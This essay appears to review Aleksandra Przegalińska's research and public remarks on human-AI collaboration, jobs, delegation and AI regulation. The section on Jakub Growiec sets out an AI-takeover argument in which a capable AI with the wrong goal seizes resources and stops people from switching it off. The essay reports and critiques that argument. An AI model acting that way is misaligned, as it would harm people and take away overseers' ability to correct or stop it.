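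One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discussed in 2024 helps explain why. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. People improved a great deal with the AI, but they must have overruled it in many cases where it was right. In another task, people had to identify birds from pictures. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

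The averages in the 2024 analysis fit this. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). So synergy is possible, but the person has to contribute something the AI lacks.

In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This agrees with Przegalińska's advice to choose how closely the AI is involved at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

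Augmentation can be valuable without synergy. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did as well at developing new products as teams without it. A company would care about that result whether or not the AI could have done the job alone. How well the AI performs alone also matters less when a person has to stay involved, as is sometimes the case for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

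### From GPT-4o to the agents of 2026

GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, and the newest agents can do long pieces of knowledge work with little help. For *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents searched for the studies, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. In random samples, an agent from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers it checked. The human researchers checked only small samples.

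Some of Przegalińska's result may carry over to such agents. A better model doesn't give Lena a longer attention span, and an agent that sends her more suggestions, faster, could distract her more. But an agent can also work alone for hours and then deliver a finished proposal. This matches neither the close partner nor the distant one in the experiment, and we can't tell from the experiment how well people judge work they took no part in.

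The advice to leave the final choice to people is the part most likely to become outdated. It makes sense if people choose better than the AI, but the experiment never had GPT-4o pick an idea by itself. If a newer agent picks better ideas than Lena, giving her the final say could make the choice worse, as happened with the hotel reviews, even if she had no distractions.

Newer models do not guarantee better joint work either. The experiment in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) included both human-only teams and people working with AI. Human raters found no significant advantage in the quality of the research ideas developed with AI, but an AI judge favoured the AI-assisted proposals. A repeat of Przegalińska's experiment with a current agent should therefore keep the human raters and add one group that works without AI and another in which the agent chooses the idea and writes the plan alone.

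## What does Przegalińska say in public about jobs, AI risk and regulation?

Journalists ask Przegalińska whether tasks like those in her experiments, which people did with an AI's help, will continue to need people. In 2019 she dismissed the idea that machines would replace workers wholesale, but her answers have become less reassuring since then.

### Choosing a job in 2026

In *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* ("Half of Poles Can't Keep Up with AI"), Godziński (August 2026) asked Przegalińska how to live with rapid change. She answered that being irreplaceable is a losing strategy, and Godziński took the headline from that answer.

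A translator might specialize in jokes because machines translate them badly. If someone then releases a model that translates jokes well, the translator has nothing else to offer. If this is what Przegalińska means, her own forecasts support it, because the advantages she once saw for people in logic and creative tasks no longer look safe. Her advice is also harder to follow than what she said in 2019, when she could point to the variety of activities in most occupations as a protection.

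Many Poles already find the pace of AI difficult. In June 2026 the research agency Quantify surveyed 1,000 adults for ClickMeeting, a Polish platform for webinars and online training. Godziński reports that 12% very often felt they were not keeping up with AI, and another 38% sometimes did. The combined figure differed little by age, at 47% among people aged 18 to 24 and 48% among those over fifty. It was higher among women (57%) than men (43%). Young people seem no more at ease with AI than older people, though ClickMeeting benefits when people feel they need training, and feeling behind is very different from losing a job.

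In June 2026, in naTemat's *Czy człowiek jest w stanie odebrać pracę AI?* ("Can a Human Take Work Away from AI?"), Przegalińska discussed whether people can win work back from AI. In a second naTemat article from the same conversation, *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?* ("A Safe Occupation for Young People in the AI Era?"), she said it is a mistake to choose a career only out of fear of AI, because work makes up so much of everyday life. She said people who are interested in metalwork or carpentry should do it.

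So she doesn't advise everyone to learn a trade. That seems right, since a trade will pay less if thousands of frightened office workers enter it at once. But the word "only" in her advice matters, because someone who would be equally happy as a carpenter or a copywriter has good reason to ask which job AI is more likely to affect.

The best-known Polish figure comes from NASK, a state research institute, and the International Labour Organization, which estimated in 2025 that 30.3% of jobs in Poland are exposed to generative AI, meaning that AI could do some of the tasks involved. A bookkeeper's job is exposed if AI can enter invoices and draft reminders to late payers. The employer might then dismiss the bookkeeper, hire no replacement when they retire, or have them spend more time advising clients. The estimate is consistent with all three outcomes, so it can't show whether Przegalińska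 was too optimistic in 2019 or is too gloomy now. It may well be too low, because it predates the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer pieces of office work.

### Will people pay more for human art?

Przegalińska is bluntest about the creative industries. At the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit in Warsaw, she said that real art would survive but that generative AI was "absolutely" plundering crafts and creative sectors, most visibly advertising. Science in Poland reported the remarks in *Przegalińska: Artificial intelligence will not make real art disappear*. They most likely date from June 2025, since the summit was on 4–5 June and the article includes a photograph from November 2024.

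She described an advertisement in which someone at a cinema has to choose between an "organic" film, with people in it, and a "regular" one made by AI alone. She thought human work might likewise become a premium product, but she did not expect people to stop making their own logos, websites and music with AI.

Her tone has changed since February 2024. When Lauterbach asked her then about the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, she replied that people would stop talking about AI once it was everywhere, just as nobody questions using PowerPoint instead of a graphic designer.

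Someone might pay extra for human work for two reasons. The first is that it is better. Przegalińska told Lauterbach that human voices would become more nuanced while AI would "play with the average", and in a podcast that TechGuide had released by April 2025, she warned that people who rely too much on AI tend to get generic results. A premium for quality lasts only as long as the human work is better. The second reason is that buyers care who made the thing, as they may with a hand-knitted jumper that is no warmer than a factory one. Better models don't threaten that premium, as long as buyers can tell which work people made.

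Even if she is right, the premium may help only a few. Hand-made furniture still exists and is expensive, but most people sit on factory-made chairs. Art could similarly survive while most illustrators who drew for advertisements lose that income.

### The equaliser and the first job

In the 2024 interview, Przegalińska called technology and AI "the great equalizer". She argued that before 2023, people who wanted to use AI seriously had to commit early to programming, data science and machine learning, but that now anyone can type a request and get a result, whatever their education.

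This is hard to dispute as a claim about access, but equal access doesn't guarantee equal results. In her own marketing experiment, experienced users mostly did better than novices. By the time of the TechGuide podcast, she herself was saying that everyone has the tools and the difference lies in how people use them. She recommended writing detailed requests that explain the goal, audience and context, and starting a new conversation when a long one gets worse. These are skills, so people who have them will get better results from the same tools.

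Lauterbach then asked how beginners will learn if AI does the work that used to train them. As a new employee at the consulting firm McKinsey, Lauterbach had done numerical analysis and collected data for comparisons, and this was the training for everything that came later. Przegalińska answered that organisations would deliberately let people learn, even where technology could do all the work. She said AI would teach and supervise juniors, so they would develop quickly, and being a junior would depend more on psychological maturity than on ability.

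Izabela Grabowska, a sociologist who also works at Kozminski University, was less hopeful in December 2026, when she warned about AI's effect on young people's first jobs. The two views are partly compatible, since an AI tutor may well help junior analysts learn in one year what used to take three, but only if they get hired.

Przegalińska's answer is weakest on why employers would train beginners. A firm that pays a beginner to do slowly what AI does in a minute bears the whole cost of the training, and a competitor can then hire the trained analyst. Some firms will accept this because they will need senior staff in ten years. Others will hope other firms do the training, and if enough of them do, there will be too few senior staff. Her prediction therefore depends on unusually patient employers or outside help, such as subsidised traineeships. Figures on how many graduates Polish firms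 hire, in exposed occupations and in others, would test her prediction better than the total number of exposed jobs.

### Which decisions should people hand over?

Przegalińska set out a more general view of delegation with Artur Modliński, a management scholar at the University of Łódź. Their article *Harnessing Autonomous Technologies* (Modliński and Przegalińska-Skierkowska, 2023) distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic gearbox changes gear whenever the speed, oil temperature or engine revolutions reach a set value, and it always works on the same assumptions. An autonomous system learns, so its decisions may change over time, but people still choose which decisions to give it.

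The authors would first automate repetitive work that frustrates people and burns them out. Take an insurer whose call-centre staff spend their days with angry customers, often go off sick and soon leave. A chatbot can send out copies of policies and sort routine complaints, which spares the staff some of this. Then a manager, pleased with the savings, also gives the chatbot calls from people whose husband or wife has just died. Staff and customers regard those conversations as essentially human, so customers turn against the brand, some join a boycott, and the insurer has to put people back on the phones.

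Modliński and Przegalińska call this last step "remanualization". It is one answer to the question naTemat asked three years later, since people sometimes get work back from machines. But in their article this happens because managers automated the wrong task, so it is a poor basis for a career.

Staff can also trust a system too little or too much. Some take back tasks that the machine was doing well, because they don't understand it. Others accept absurd recommendations. The authors cite a Polish-Italian study in which human-resources managers were more willing to accept harsh disciplinary measures when a semi-autonomous system had suggested them, and they call this "algorithmic conformism". They recommend training employees to use such systems and to watch for suspicious advice. This is hard to do well because, as the authors also say, these systems often outperform people, for example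 in radiology. An alert employee may then overrule good advice, as people did with the fake hotel reviews.

The rule about human tasks also has a gap. It depends on what staff and customers *feel* is human, which is useful to a firm that fears a boycott but doesn't settle what is right. Loan applicants might be content with a system that treats some of them unfairly without their knowing. The authors add that what is technically possible is not always ethically acceptable, but they give no test for deciding what is acceptable.

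Przegalińska came closer to such a test in 2024. She told Lauterbach that she wouldn't mind if AI picked a nearby restaurant, but that people need to consider where they want code to decide and where they want a human who is responsible. She said that when her team at Harvard builds a chatbot, much of the work is setting thresholds for when it should ask more questions and when it should hand the task back. This test is based on the stakes and on who answers for the outcome, so it would apply to the unfair loans.

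The 2023 article ends with the suggestion that people start to think of technology as a partner rather than a tool or a rival. After the experiment on proximal collaboration, Przegalińska gave AI the more modest role of consultant, at least when people choose between projects.

### The dangers she stresses

Przegalińska thinks people lose control to technology mostly by giving it away. In 2024 she told Lauterbach that people easily fall into "pessimistic determinism", the belief that technology will manage us and that we will trust whatever it recommends. She wanted people to pay attention to how decisions are made, and she expected new jobs in explaining what AI systems do.

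She also expected deepfakes, which imitate real people, to have massive consequences. People can already ask an avatar of Marilyn Monroe what she would do today. A company might "hire" a simulation of a famous technology chief whom it could never afford, and Przegalińska wondered how the simulation's advice would affect the team. This worry is less familiar than election fakes, and it is a good one, because people may find it awkward to disagree with the technology chief even when they all know he is a simulation.

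She did not discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in that interview or in the article with Modliński. The article mentions a Russian robot, Promobot, that supposedly escaped from its laboratory and disrupted traffic. Modliński and Przegalińska treat the escape as a laughable publicity stunt and regret the apocalyptic articles that followed. They were probably right about the robot, but a staged escape is not evidence about whether a real one could happen. *Converging Minds* is more relevant here because it argues against pursuing artificial general intelligence partly on grounds of risk.

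Przegalińska's clearest statement on machine consciousness is from 2020, when she denied that AI systems were anywhere near it. She was talking about much weaker systems than today's, and did not return to the question with Modliński or Lauterbach.

### Growiec's case that AI may destroy humanity

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, is far more worried. In *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* ("The Best of All Possible Worlds"), Growiec (2025) argues that nobody understands exactly what happens inside today's AI models or can control it. The models keep improving because of scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come from more data and computing power. This improvement need not stop at the human level. The physicist Stephen Hawking pointed out that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. Researchers have not solved alignment,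 the problem of making an AI pursue what people actually want. Growiec concludes that if they build general AI, humanity will very probably lose control of it.

Losing control of an AI wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, so the argument needs a further step. The usual one is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. A capable enough AI with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to take the resources people need to live and to stop people from switching it off, even if it had no hostility toward them.

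Growiec and Przegalińska start from different premises, though they were writing about different questions and not responding to each other. In their article, Przegalińska and Modliński treat delegation as something people control, and when a system fails at work, they blame managers who did not know enough rather than the technology. Growiec sees the problem in the technology itself. A manager may choose carefully which tasks to give an AI and still not know what it will do with them.

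Przegalińska and Growiec also differ on how long people will have something to add. Her idea of partnership assumes that people bring something AI lacks. If Growiec is right about scaling, AI might eventually surpass people in judgement too, and human involvement would then add little.

Growiec's first step is weaker than it sounds, because people can control something without knowing how it works inside. They rode horses for thousands of years without understanding horses' brains. But no horse was going to become cleverer than its rider, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about scaling. That premise looks stronger now than when Growiec wrote, because AI has become much more capable since February 2025. The step from lost control to extinction is still the least certain part. But advice about delegation works only on systems that do what people delegate to them, whether or not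 one accepts that step.

### Rules for AI

In July 2026, after Przegalińska had joined the prime minister's advisory council, Poland's president signed an act that puts AI under stricter control, according to Interia Biznes' *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna* ("An End to Surveillance by AI"). The article also reports plans for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test systems under official supervision. On 18 September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chose Pamela Krzypkowska to head a new Commission for the Development and Security of AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports that Krzypkowska wants the commission to deal first with the labelling of deepfakes, and to give the public simple, reliable information about incidents involving AI.

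Przegalińska's own most specific proposal is about copyright. In remarks on art that Science in Poland published, she said that technology companies that train AI on artists' work must reach agreements with them, and that the artists should receive a "digital dividend". She thought this was slowly beginning to happen. She did not say how to calculate the dividend, which is the difficult part, because a model learns from so many works that it is hard to tell how much any one drawing contributed to a new image. A flat payment to everyone whose work a company used would be simple, but probably tiny. Payment for each imitation of a recognisable style would reach fewer artists and give them more, but someone would have to decide what counts as imitation.

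Her comment on European regulation is older and more general. In February 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act became law, she told Lauterbach that the European rules were trying to draw attention to who makes decisions. That fairly describes one part of the Act, which provides for human oversight of high-risk systems such as those employers use in hiring. Her research with Modliński suggests why requiring human oversight may not be enough. The human-resources managers in the Polish-Italian study were responsible for the decision but still leaned towards the punishment the system suggested.

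Przegalińska did not call for a pause in AI development in her interview with Lauterbach or her article with Modliński. A pause would do little about the harms she describes there, because managers can defer too readily to existing systems. A pause makes much more sense if, as Growiec assumes, the danger grows with each more capable model and researchers need time to solve alignment first.
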